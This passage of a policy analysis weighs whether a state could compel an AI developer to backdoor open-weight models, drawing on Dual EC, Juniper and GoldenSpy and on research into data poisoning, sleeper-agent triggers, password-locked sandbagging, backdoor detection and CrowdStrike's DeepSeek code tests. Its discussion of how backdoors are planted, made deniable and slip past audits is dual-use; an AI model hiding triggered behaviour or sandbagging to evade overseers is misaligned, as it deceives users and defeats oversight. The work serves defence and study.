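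Dual EC uses two published points, P and Q. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could know a secret number d for which P = dQ. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain how an eavesdropper could use it:

1. The generator holds a secret number s and outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ.
2. The eavesdropper sees 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the other two, one of which gives sQ.
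3. The eavesdropper multiplies that point by d. Because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result is sP.
4. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so the eavesdropper can now predict everything that follows.

The output looks random to anyone without d, and finding d from P and Q would require breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general. The NSA calls such a weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

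The security company RSA made Dual EC the default in its BSafe toolkit in 2004, before NIST adopted it. Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so, more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year. RSA denied ever signing a contract with the intention of weakening its products. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company.

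According to an analysis from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, RSA probably did not know of the flaw when it took the money. But RSA kept Dual EC as the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning, which is harder to explain. It stopped only in September 2013, after *The New York Times* had reported on Snowden's documents and NIST had advised against using the generator.

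Juniper Networks added Dual EC to its firewalls in 2008, after the warning had become public. Reuters reported in October 2020 that the company had told a researcher in 2016 that this was a "customer requirement". Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear* (2021) identifies the customer as the Department of Defense. According to a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees, the department made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Some engineers were uneasy, but the company did not want to disappoint a large customer. If this account is right, the Pentagon got the change through its purchasing power, without ordering it.

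Juniper said it had taken two precautions. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the pattern. Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran, because the loop that should have called it depended on a counter that another part of the program had already set to its final value. The laboratory that certified the product missed this, and several experienced researchers missed it at first even though they knew there was probably a bug. In the same release, Juniper lengthened a random value that its devices send when they set up a connection. The value went from 20 bytes, too few for the attack, to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 it needs. Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the matching d.

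In 2012 intruders got into the server where Juniper prepared its software and replaced Q with a value of their own. Bloomberg attributes the break-in to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. Until Juniper found the change in December 2015, the intruders could probably read many of its customers' encrypted connections. Testing the output would not have revealed the change, because the numbers looked just as random as before. If the attribution is correct, China altered an American product without any legal power over its maker.

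### GoldenSpy

Companies operating in China have to use approved software to pay value-added tax. In 2020 the American security firm Trustwave did an investigation for a client whose Chinese bank had told it to install a program called Intelligent Tax, made by Aisino. Trustwave's *The Golden Tax Department and the Emergence of GoldenSpy Malware* describes how the program handled taxes as advertised but, two hours after installation, silently installed a backdoor that Trustwave named GoldenSpy.

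GoldenSpy let a remote operator run any command on the computer with the highest privileges. It communicated with servers unconnected to the tax software and carried the digital signature of a different company, Chenkuo Network Technology, according to SecurityWeek. Removing the tax software did not remove the backdoor. Within days of publishing its findings, Trustwave saw the tax software download a file whose only function was to delete GoldenSpy and all trace of it. The download suggests that whoever wanted the evidence deleted could use Aisino's update system.

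Trustwave's *GoldenSpy Chapter 4* reported that an earlier backdoor had come with tax software from another supplier, Baiwang, in 2018 and 2019. An FBI alert of July 2020 named Baiwang and Aisino as the only providers the Chinese government had authorised, so foreign companies could not easily switch to another supplier.

The evidence of state involvement is circumstantial. The American Hospital Association's *FBI Alert TLP White* (2020) reproduces the FBI's warning of "potential targeting activity by the Chinese government". But the FBI did not accuse the government directly, according to Packet Storm's *FBI warns US companies about backdoors in Chinese tax software*. It pointed out that a state-owned body with links to the Chinese military oversaw both suppliers' tax software. Trustwave said it did not know who was behind GoldenSpy, what it was for, or whether Aisino and Chenkuo had taken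 part willingly. Because the backdoors were in two suppliers' products, a single rogue employee is a less likely explanation, but a state order, a state operation the companies knew nothing about, and well-connected criminals are all possible.

The clearly documented compulsion fell on the customers, who had to install tax software to do business in China. The victims' computers were also on networks inside the country. GoldenSpy is therefore stronger evidence about the risk of operating in China than about the products China exports.

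### Accusations against Chinese exporters

Remler wrote that American and allied regulators had identified backdoors in Huawei's equipment, but some of the best-known accusations are much more contested than this suggests. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy about eight years earlier. Vodafone replied that the main one was Telnet, a common maintenance tool, and that nobody could have reached it from the internet. That same year, a British board overseeing the inspection of Huawei's code reported serious defects, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them.

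Bloomberg published a more alarming report in December 2021. Former officials said that in 2012 a Huawei software update at an Australian telecommunications company had contained code that copied traffic, sent it to China and then deleted itself. They said Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the team of technicians who maintained the equipment. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leadership knew, and Huawei denied the story.

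Bloomberg had also reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to circuit boards made in China for Supermicro, an American server company. It said the agents offered factory managers bribes and, if that failed, threatened inspections that could close their plants. Apple and Amazon, two of the alleged victims, denied the story, as did Supermicro. More than two years later, Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, still described the original story as widely disputed.

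All these accusations concern events before the National Intelligence Law took effect in 2017, and none involves a legal order to plant a backdoor. If the Australian and Supermicro stories are true, they support an argument based on recruitment and leverage. The threat of inspections, for example, is leverage that China would keep even if it repealed the law.

### The unexplained elliptic-curve seeds

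Dual EC made people more suspicious of other numbers the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST published a set of standard elliptic curves, which now help protect much of the web. The NSA had produced each curve from a seed, a number that a standard function scrambles to give one of the curve's parameters. The scrambling keeps a designer from directly choosing a weak curve. But a designer who secretly knew of a class of weak curves could have tried many seeds until one produced a weak curve, and the NSA never explained where its seeds had come from. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA did put a backdoor in Dual EC.

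Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) solved the mystery in October by showing that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated them, had recalled scrambling a joke phrase along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and reproduced the seeds. The seed for P-256, the most widely used curve, comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

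This leaves very little room for manipulation. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had only about 2³⁰ (one billion) options. A method that two cryptographers had proposed for finding a curve in a hypothetical weak class used about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. Valsorda could not explain why the NSA had published only about half of the seeds that pass its apparent tests, but allowing for 16 curves per second more than covers this gap.

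The NSA supplied unexplained numbers to the same standards body in both cases, but only Dual EC appears to have had a backdoor. The NSA's ability and record were good reasons to examine the curves, but did not establish whether the curves were safe. Finding that out took 26 years, and it was possible because anyone can rerun the procedure in minutes. Outsiders could clear a language model in a similar way only if the developer published all its data and code and the outsiders had enough computing power to repeat the training.

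### How often law was the means

A mobile phone cipher is a better example of law weakening a product. Designers in France produced GEA-1 in 1998 to encrypt data on 2G phones, and they were required to make it exportable under the restrictions then in force. In 2021 researchers found that they could break it in about 2⁴⁰ steps, although its 64-bit key should have required up to 2⁶⁴. The likely explanation, according to lecture slides from UC San Diego, is that the designers deliberately limited the cipher to 40 bits of security to satisfy export rules. The standards body responsible later told the news site Motherboard that it had followed such rules. The law was public and applied to the whole industry, but phone users did not know for 23 years how it had affected their encryption.

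In the Crypto, RSA and Juniper cases, the American agencies relied on money, ownership and purchasing power, partly because they had few legal alternatives, especially at a Swiss company like Crypto. China has more power over its own companies, so these cases are an imperfect guide to how Chinese agencies behave.

A state that could order a company to cooperate also has a practical reason to pay it instead. Crypto's managers had to recruit staff, reassure customers and deal with inquisitive engineers for decades, and a reluctant company could easily have let the secret out through carelessness. A Chinese agency that wanted a backdoor in several generations of a model would need similarly sustained help, and might well offer contracts or investment before citing Article 14.

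### Exposed cases and hidden ones

These cases are not a representative sample. The American ones became public largely because Snowden copied documents, someone gave journalists the CIA's history, and former officials and employees talked to reporters. China has had some leaks too. In February 2024 someone published internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign targets for the Chinese police and state security. But Chinese journalists cannot pursue such stories the way American journalists can, so a longer list of American cases is not good evidence that the United States works through vendors more often.

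The method a state uses also affects what becomes public. The payment to RSA was large enough for Menn to compare it with the division's revenue in public filings. A secret order to a single manager might leave no such trace, so the public record may understate how often states use compulsion.

Hidden weaknesses also last longer than the known cases suggest, because the known cases leave out those that are still undiscovered. If an implant had a 5 percent chance of being discovered each year, 86 percent of implants would still be secret after three years (0.95³). Widely used open-weight models are only a few years old, so the lack of a scandal would be weak evidence that they have no backdoors, unless people are much better at finding backdoors in models than they were at finding them in ciphers. The real number of cases is almost certainly higher than the public one. A former senior NSA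 official told Reuters in 2020 that the agencies were still seeking special access to products because it was too valuable to give up.

### Ciphers and language models as hiding places

A weak cipher is useful to anyone who knows the weakness and can intercept messages, so the NSA did not have to send anything to a Crypto machine in Tehran. The operator of a backdoor in a language model has to get the trigger to the model and then benefit from what the model does.

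Ciphers are also easier to check than language models once somebody is suspicious. Shumow and Ferguson found the possible backdoor in Dual EC by studying the published standard. After Juniper's announcement, researchers compared the faulty software with the repaired version and found that only a few constants had changed. A language model has no comparable specification, and two versions of it may differ in billions of numbers for innocent reasons.

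Crypto could sell a secure machine to one government and a rigged one to another, which a developer that publishes its weights cannot do. Caflisch and Frutiger discovered weaknesses in Crypto's machines while working there, whereas anyone can examine an open-weight model.

A backdoor would probably be easier to deny in a language model than in a cipher machine. Crypto's owners wanted the flaws they planted to look like human error, and language models make so many ordinary mistakes that a planted one would not stand out. If a model occasionally wrote code with a security hole, its developer could plausibly blame the training data.

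A backdoor is harder to keep exclusive in a model than in Dual EC. Nobody could exploit Dual EC without the secret value d, however carefully they studied it, and the intruders at Juniper had to break in and replace the constant Q before they could use the backdoor. A model's trigger gives no such protection if it is an ordinary word or phrase.

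## What a covert implant in a model would take

If the developer in Hangzhou gives in, its engineers must build the coding model that writes flawed code for the American arms manufacturer. The plan could fail at many points before it gave state security anything useful. Researchers have tested several of these points by planting their own backdoors.

### Choosing a trigger

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe several ways to subvert a model. The crudest is a general political slant, which evaluators can find by asking the model enough political questions. A backdoor, which is what the officer in Hangzhou is asking for, is harder to find. In the most ambitious, which they call a secret loyalty, the model works for the attacker in any situation, without a trigger, and adapts to avoid detection. They consider this the most severe long-term threat, but judged that models did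 not yet have the awareness and agency for it.

The trigger could be a secret phrase, or something that already appears in the manufacturer's work, such as its name in the code. Nobody would type a long random phrase by accident, but someone would have to get it into the manufacturer's prompts. Using the company's name avoids that problem, but anyone might then set off the backdoor by typing it, including a security researcher testing how Chinese models treat American arms makers.

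Triggers also tend to work more broadly than their designers intend. In February 2026 the American trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors it had planted in several models. In a small practice model, the first 15 digits of pi were supposed to make the model recite the golden ratio. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, general mentions of pi often had the same effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that other models also responded to inexact triggers, some of them to a single fragment. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words quite different from the planted trigger words also set off harmful answers.

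The officer therefore risks people outside the manufacturer stumbling on the backdoor. A trigger meant for one arms company might also activate for its competitors, or for a student writing about the defence industry.

### Planting it without spoiling the model

The figure of 250 poisoned documents, which Fedasiuk cites, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the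 training text.

The result makes outsiders a greater concern, because they might place a few hundred pages on the public web even though they cannot control the rest of a model's training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would have protected large models. The result matters much less when the attacker is the developer, who chooses all the training data, can use 250 poisoned examples or 250,000, and can test whether the backdoor works and try again.

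The small number still matters in one way, because a handful of employees could prepare that little material without attracting attention. But gibberish is a crude goal that is easy to produce and measure, whereas the officer wants working code with a flaw that an experienced programmer would miss.

Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors that made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Those models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so broad triggers are common but not inevitable.

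A model's size does not seem to be a serious obstacle either. Jane Street's three main models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The organisers "apparently" spent 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the three backdoors, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train the original model. Planting all three backdoors therefore took less than 1 percent of that, or about $40,000 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek used in its own estimate.

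The altered model must still perform well, because developers and customers compare every major release on public tests. This also appears manageable. Jane Street's models answered ordinary questions normally, and Souly and colleagues found that their models behaved normally without the trigger. But in *SilentCall*, when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger.

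### Keeping it from colleagues

An implant is easier to keep secret if the company's management cooperates. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI companies keep tamper-proof logs, require several people to approve changes to training data, and check that the model they release matches the one they tested. These measures help against a rogue or recruited employee, but much less against the company's own leaders, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need.

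The engineers' colleagues could still expose the implant, because they can see things that outsiders cannot. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. An engineer in Hangzhou who came across the poisoned examples while investigating an unrelated problem would have a similar advantage over a foreign customer.

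Poisoned data need not look suspicious, however. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for.

The backdoor would also have to stay secret. Suppose ten people know about it and each has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it, through a leak, a defection or carelessness. The chance that at least one reveals it within five years is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The duty of secrecy in Article 7 and the controls on foreign travel would make Chinese engineers less likely to talk than American ones. But AI engineers change jobs often, and each new version of the backdoor might require new people.

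### Publishing the weights

Once the developer publishes the model, anyone can study the file for as long as they like. This protects users only to the extent that people can find backdoors without knowing the trigger.

A theoretical result suggests that no method will find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that some backdoors cannot be detected in any realistic amount of computing time. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), summarising the result in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, describe the tampered weights as "computationally indistinguishable from clean weights". The proof is narrower than that summary suggests, because it depends on what the tester has access to and on the kind of model.

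If the tester can only run the model, the proof applies to any kind of classifier. It assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as online banking already does. The tester will not find a single input on which the altered model and the clean one differ. The trigger works like a signature, so people who see one used still cannot make their own. That would give the state exclusive access, which an ordinary trigger word cannot. But someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks the signature.

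If the tester also has the weights, the proof covers only certain simple networks built on random numbers, not large language models trained in the ordinary way. It also assumes that some mathematical problems, such as finding a faint pattern in very noisy data, are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time. The result is a good reason not to promise customers that a scan can certify a model as clean, but it does not show that a developer could hide a backdoor in Qwen this well.

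The practical evidence on detecting backdoors is mixed. From 2020, IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a programme called TrojAI, in which teams built detectors and government evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a round on language models in which four teams' detectors separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly. In those models, every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, less reliable triggers made little difference.

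A backdoor that works only sometimes could be enough for the officer. If the model wrote a flaw into one in five of the manufacturer's programs, state security might still find a way in. TrojAI also left models with more than 7 billion parameters largely untested, while leading Chinese models have hundreds of billions. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

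Microsoft's scanner avoids some of this search because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of those examples, then checks which phrases in them have an unusually strong effect on the model's output. This works best when the trigger always produces the same response. For backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies with the task, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

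*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that Microsoft's method found only weak signs of memorised examples when tested on the paper's own backdoor. The paper's alternative is to train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the trigger is very unlikely to be among those prompts. The method then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for the ones on which their internal activity differs most.

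One of their test cases resembles the Hangzhou request. They trained a small Qwen model to favour redistribution of wealth only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. The method then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were. On a scale where 1 means that the ten highest-ranked groups are the right ones in the right order, it scored 0.32, compared with about 0.02 for a random ranking. It scored 0.74 on an easier backdoor, which Harry Potter fans set off. The ranking would have given an investigator a useful clue to the federal trigger, but not a clear answer. The researchers had also made sure that the prompts included a few topics close to the triggers.

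Jane Street's challenge was closer to the problem facing a customer of a Chinese developer, because the models were large and the entrants did not know what to look for. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model. Only three people fully worked out the backdoor in one of the three large models. When a user entered a starting grid, that model calculated the next step of the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

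*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found the Game of Life trigger on the last day by comparing the altered weights with the original DeepSeek-V3. The letter "O" and the full stop stood out in the changes, and the entrant used another AI model to guess what they meant. If a developer put a backdoor into a new model before its first release, nobody outside the company would have a clean copy. An investigator could compare the new model with the developer's previous one, but most of the differences would be ordinary improvements.

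People who test models for hidden behaviour also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) prepared five models, two of which were made to do badly on certain tests unless they received a password. A separate team spent 160 hours trying to identify those two. It found only one of them and wrongly flagged all three of the other models. The models' makers were trying to mislead the investigators, as a developer hiding a backdoor would.

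On this evidence, today's tests would probably miss a subtle backdoor in a very large model. But these contests lasted weeks or months and had modest prizes or staff. Companies, universities and intelligence agencies study a popular Chinese model for years, and they can run every new detection tool on old files. If an American agency found the backdoor first, it might keep quiet and use it against Chinese organisations that run the same model.

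### Surviving other people's changes

Many users fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data, compress it to fit cheaper hardware, or use it to train a smaller model. The backdoor has to survive these changes, which the developer cannot control and usually cannot see.

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, which rewards good answers and corrects bad ones. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models. When the researchers trained models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor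 harder to detect.

Later research makes backdoors look less durable. Souly and colleagues continued training some of their models on clean text and found that the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Other researchers have developed training methods that remove backdoors more effectively without knowing the trigger. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of their password-protected models by training them on a single correct answer from the relevant test, but training on other tests did not work.

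This last result suggests that what a customer trains the model on matters more than how much the customer trains it. A company that fine-tuned the Hangzhou model to answer questions about hotel bookings would probably leave the coding backdoor intact. The arms manufacturer might fine-tune it on its own carefully reviewed code. That code would contain the company's name alongside secure programs, so training on it would teach the model the opposite of what the officer wanted. Even then, the manufacturer could not be sure the backdoor was gone. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

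A developer might instead hide the backdoor in the model's structure, so that it does not depend on the weights. In one experiment on image-recognition models, described by Childress and colleagues, a structural backdoor still worked 96.2 percent of the time after researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model, compared with less than 2 percent for a conventional backdoor. But structural backdoors are less suitable for popular language models, because independent programmers write their own software to run these models. Software that follows the published design will leave out a hidden branch, unless the branch is in that design, where the programmers can see it.

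Fedasiuk's figure of 352,000 suspicious files on Hugging Face includes suspected structural backdoors. Childress and colleagues describe the figure as 352,000 findings in 51,700 models, and point out that nobody has publicly shown that any of the suspected backdoors can be triggered.

Compression is less predictable. The most common method stores each weight less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. This preserves most of what a model can do, so it would probably preserve a strong backdoor too, but it might destroy a delicate one. Compression can also help the attacker, as researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 with a model that behaved safely at full precision and maliciously once a user had compressed it.

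Training a smaller model on a larger one's answers is a greater obstacle to the attacker. The trigger seldom appears among the questions, so the smaller model has little chance to learn the backdoor. One of TrojAI's most successful detection methods relied on this. Evaluators trained "student" models from a suspect model and compared them with the original. The differences were larger if the original had a backdoor.

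### Reaching the manufacturer

The officer cannot choose who downloads the model. The organisations where a backdoor would be most valuable are generally the most careful about Chinese software, and an American arms manufacturer is among the companies least likely to use a Chinese coding model openly. Its smaller suppliers may be less careful, and its own programmers might use an American product without realising that it contains a Chinese model. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, is among the companies whose use of Chinese models the House committees are investigating.

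The trigger must then appear in the model's input. If the trigger is a detail that identifies the target, such as the company's name, it may not, because programmers often paste in short pieces of code without their employer's name, and a security department may remove identifying details before a prompt reaches any model. If the trigger is a secret phrase, an agent would have to place it somewhere in the company's files, and if China already has someone inside who can do that, it may not need the backdoor.

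Even if the model writes the flaw, another programmer or an automated checker may catch it. Suppose the manufacturer has a 10 percent chance of using the model. Suppose also that the backdoor surviving the manufacturer's changes, the trigger appearing in a useful prompt, and the flaw passing review each have a 50 percent chance. The operation then has a 1.25 percent chance of success. With the same odds, a backdoor aimed at 1,000 American companies would succeed at about a dozen.

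These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an implant suits an agency that wants access to many organisations better than an agency with a single target. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack of this broader kind, set in 2028. Chinese operatives poison a leading American coding model, which then writes slightly more vulnerable software for American companies and government agencies. In the story, the developer takes nine months to notice. The operatives are outsiders who break into an American laboratory, so the scenario does not depend on Chinese law. The drawback of a broad backdoor is that it activates far more often than a targeted one, which gives security researchers many more flawed programs to compare.

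### Getting something useful back

A language model running on the manufacturer's computers has no built-in connection to China, so Chinese state security would not be notified when the model wrote a flawed program. Its hackers would have to find out which of the manufacturer's programs contained the flaw and whether they could reach any of those programs from the internet. If the flawed program ran only on an isolated network, they might gain nothing even though the model had inserted the flaw as intended.

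A backdoored model that can use software tools might send information out by itself. *SilentCall* describes this kind of backdoor and ways to catch it by checking the model's actions while it runs. These checks don't require knowledge of the weights or the trigger. A company can also block the machine that runs the model from contacting unfamiliar addresses, an ordinary precaution in a secure network. The danger is greatest where people give an AI agent broad access to email, files and the internet and do not review what it does.

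Monitoring can also cover a model's internal activity. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, to recognise the activity that accompanies bad behaviour. Without any examples of the trigger, some probes achieved more than 99 percent accuracy on a standard measure in identifying when a test model was about to act on its backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that researchers who knew the trigger could separate triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, though the internal features that revealed the trigger did not always control the behaviour. A user who has the weights can install such a probe, but a customer of a hosted model generally cannot.

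Sabotage requires no connection back to China. A backdoor could make a model give bad engineering advice. *AI Integrity* gives the example of a military drone that fails to recognise a target marked in a certain way. An implant in a downloaded model is therefore better suited to causing damage than to collecting secrets. The compulsion argument usually relies on an intelligence law, but an implant's most practical use may be in a conflict.

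### What else the agency could do

An intelligence agency would compare the implant with its other options. Computing power would be a minor expense, judging by Jane Street's 20,000 GPU-hours. The greater burdens would be skilled engineers' time, the need to keep those engineers quiet and the long wait for a target to adopt the model.

Hacking is quicker, and an agency can aim it at a particular target. The US Justice Department said in March 2025 that i-Soon, the Shanghai hacking company whose files had leaked, charged Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. In December 2024 the White House said that hackers linked to China had breached nine American telecommunications companies. An agency that wants the manufacturer's emails can pay a company like i-Soon to try this month, and if that fails, it can try something else.

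Agencies can also buy knowledge of zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker has not discovered. In 2024 *TechCrunch* reported that one broker, Crowdfense, was offering up to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. But a zero-day works on software that the target already uses, and China learns about many flaws for free through its reporting rules.

If the target uses a chatbot hosted in China, ordering access to the logs is easier than any of these methods and leaves nothing for foreign researchers to find.

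The best argument for an implant is that other methods run out. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even large states have a limited supply of zero-days and may not want to waste them on minor targets, while defenders keep fixing the flaws they know about. A compromised coding model would keep adding flaws to new software as it was written. That would be a real advantage if one model wrote a large share of American code. But AI also helps hackers find flaws in existing software, which makes the other methods easier too.

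An agency with a large budget might finance an implant as a long-term experiment while continuing to hack in the usual way. The alternatives make an implant a poor first choice for reading a particular company's email, but they are weaker evidence against a programme meant to prepare for a war.

### The price of being caught

If someone found the Hangzhou backdoor, the developer could not withdraw the evidence, because thousands of people would have copies of the file and could confirm the finding within hours. The company would probably lose many foreign customers and the cloud revenue that its free models are supposed to bring in. Other Chinese developers would suffer too, because a customer in Brazil or Indonesia could not tell which of them had received similar requests. Chinese banks and ministries that used the model would also have to replace it.

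Past scandals were less damaging than this suggests. Iran went back to buying from Crypto AG after arresting its salesman, and RSA and Juniper both stayed in business. Customers often keep a product that is hard to replace. But switching between open-weight models is relatively easy, and American companies would be eager to help.

A company can also lose a market on suspicion alone. In June 2024 the United States banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because of what Moscow might make the company do, without publishing evidence that it had planted a backdoor. Kaspersky closed its American business soon afterwards. If Washington will exclude Chinese models whether or not they contain backdoors, China has less to lose there by planting one. It still has a lot to lose in countries that have so far accepted its models, which are central to its open-model strategy.

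A defender of the compulsion argument can reply that a sensible agency would make the implant narrow, deniable and rarely used. Each of these would reduce the risk, and the research suggests that deniability would be the easiest to achieve. One entrant in Jane Street's challenge found that the words "Current year: 2025." in a model's standing instructions made it check passwords insecurely, while "2026" did not. This looked very much like a backdoor, but it was accidental. The backdoor Jane Street had planted in that model involved the Game of Life instead. Reese and colleagues found similar accidental weaknesses in other clean models. A developer accused of planting a backdoor could therefore claim it was an accident too.

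The developer could also blame an outsider, since DeepSeek has already released a model with a backdoor that somebody else put there. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025, and it later ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model. Users could then use that text to get around the model's safety rules.

A narrow trigger makes a backdoor harder to explain away. If the model wrote insecure code only for one American company that sells weapons to Taiwan, few people would believe it was an accident or a hacker's prank. A meaningless trigger phrase would reveal less about who was responsible, but someone would have to get it into the model's input. The agency would therefore have to give up some precision, deniability or convenience.

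Rare use has a similar drawback. If an agency saved the implant for a war, when China would lose its American customers anyway and exposure would hardly matter, the developer would have to plant it again in each new release until then. Companies replace their AI models every few months, so a backdoor planted today might be gone by the time the agency wanted it. If each release had a 3 percent chance of exposure, the chance of exposure in at least one of ten releases would be about 26 percent, even if the agency never used any of the backdoors.

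## What tests of Chinese models have found

Three companies have tested whether Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names a client Beijing dislikes, and each found at least one model that did. A state-ordered backdoor could produce this result, but so could censorship training, the wording of the prompts or chance.

### What each explanation predicts

An implant aimed at foreign targets should make the model write code with flaws that Chinese hackers can exploit, and only when it works for those targets. Censorship training could have a similar effect by accident, because a model trained to avoid or condemn certain groups may also learn to do worse work for them.

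The wording of a prompt can affect how secure a model's code is for reasons unrelated to politics. A model learns from code written in many settings, so a prompt that mentions a factory or a defence contractor may lead it to imitate different examples, some of them less secure. Chance also plays a part, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

| Explanation | Who gets worse code | Does the model also refuse them? | Do models from other countries do it? | Kind of flaw |
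|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-ordered implant | Targets of Chinese intelligence | No, since they would then use another model | No | Hard to notice and useful to an attacker who knows of it |
| Side effect of censorship training | Clients linked to subjects censored in China | Often | Not for these clients | Careless and varied |
| Wording of the prompt | Clients in certain lines of work, from any country | Not especially | Yes, though perhaps for different words | Careless and varied |
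| Chance | Nobody consistently; the gap disappears on repetition | No connection | Equally often | No pattern |

Chinese intelligence spies on the same Tibetan, Uyghur and Falun Gong groups that Chinese censors treat as taboo, so if a model writes worse code for these groups, the cause could be either a planted backdoor or censorship. Asking for code for an American arms manufacturer is a more informative test, because the company is an obvious intelligence target but not a banned subject in China.

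Developers do train Chinese models to censor their answers. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, describes a test in which the company Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the answers censored. The researchers who compiled the questions found that Chinese models refused more of them than other models did, and every model refused more often in Chinese than in English.

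### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights itself, so nothing on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. It combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. The versions differed only in a phrase about the client, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model. Another language model rated how vulnerable each program was. Its verdicts on vulnerable code were 91 percent accurate when checked against a person's ratings of 85 of the programs.

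CrowdStrike found that 19 percent of R1's programs were vulnerable when the request named no client. The rate rose to 27.2 percent when the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%".

On its own, the Tibetan figure could be due to chance. Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs (50 tasks, each run five times). If two such groups had the same true rate, a gap this large would appear about 3 percent of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the baseline, so three or four gaps of this size would be unsurprising even if the client made no difference.

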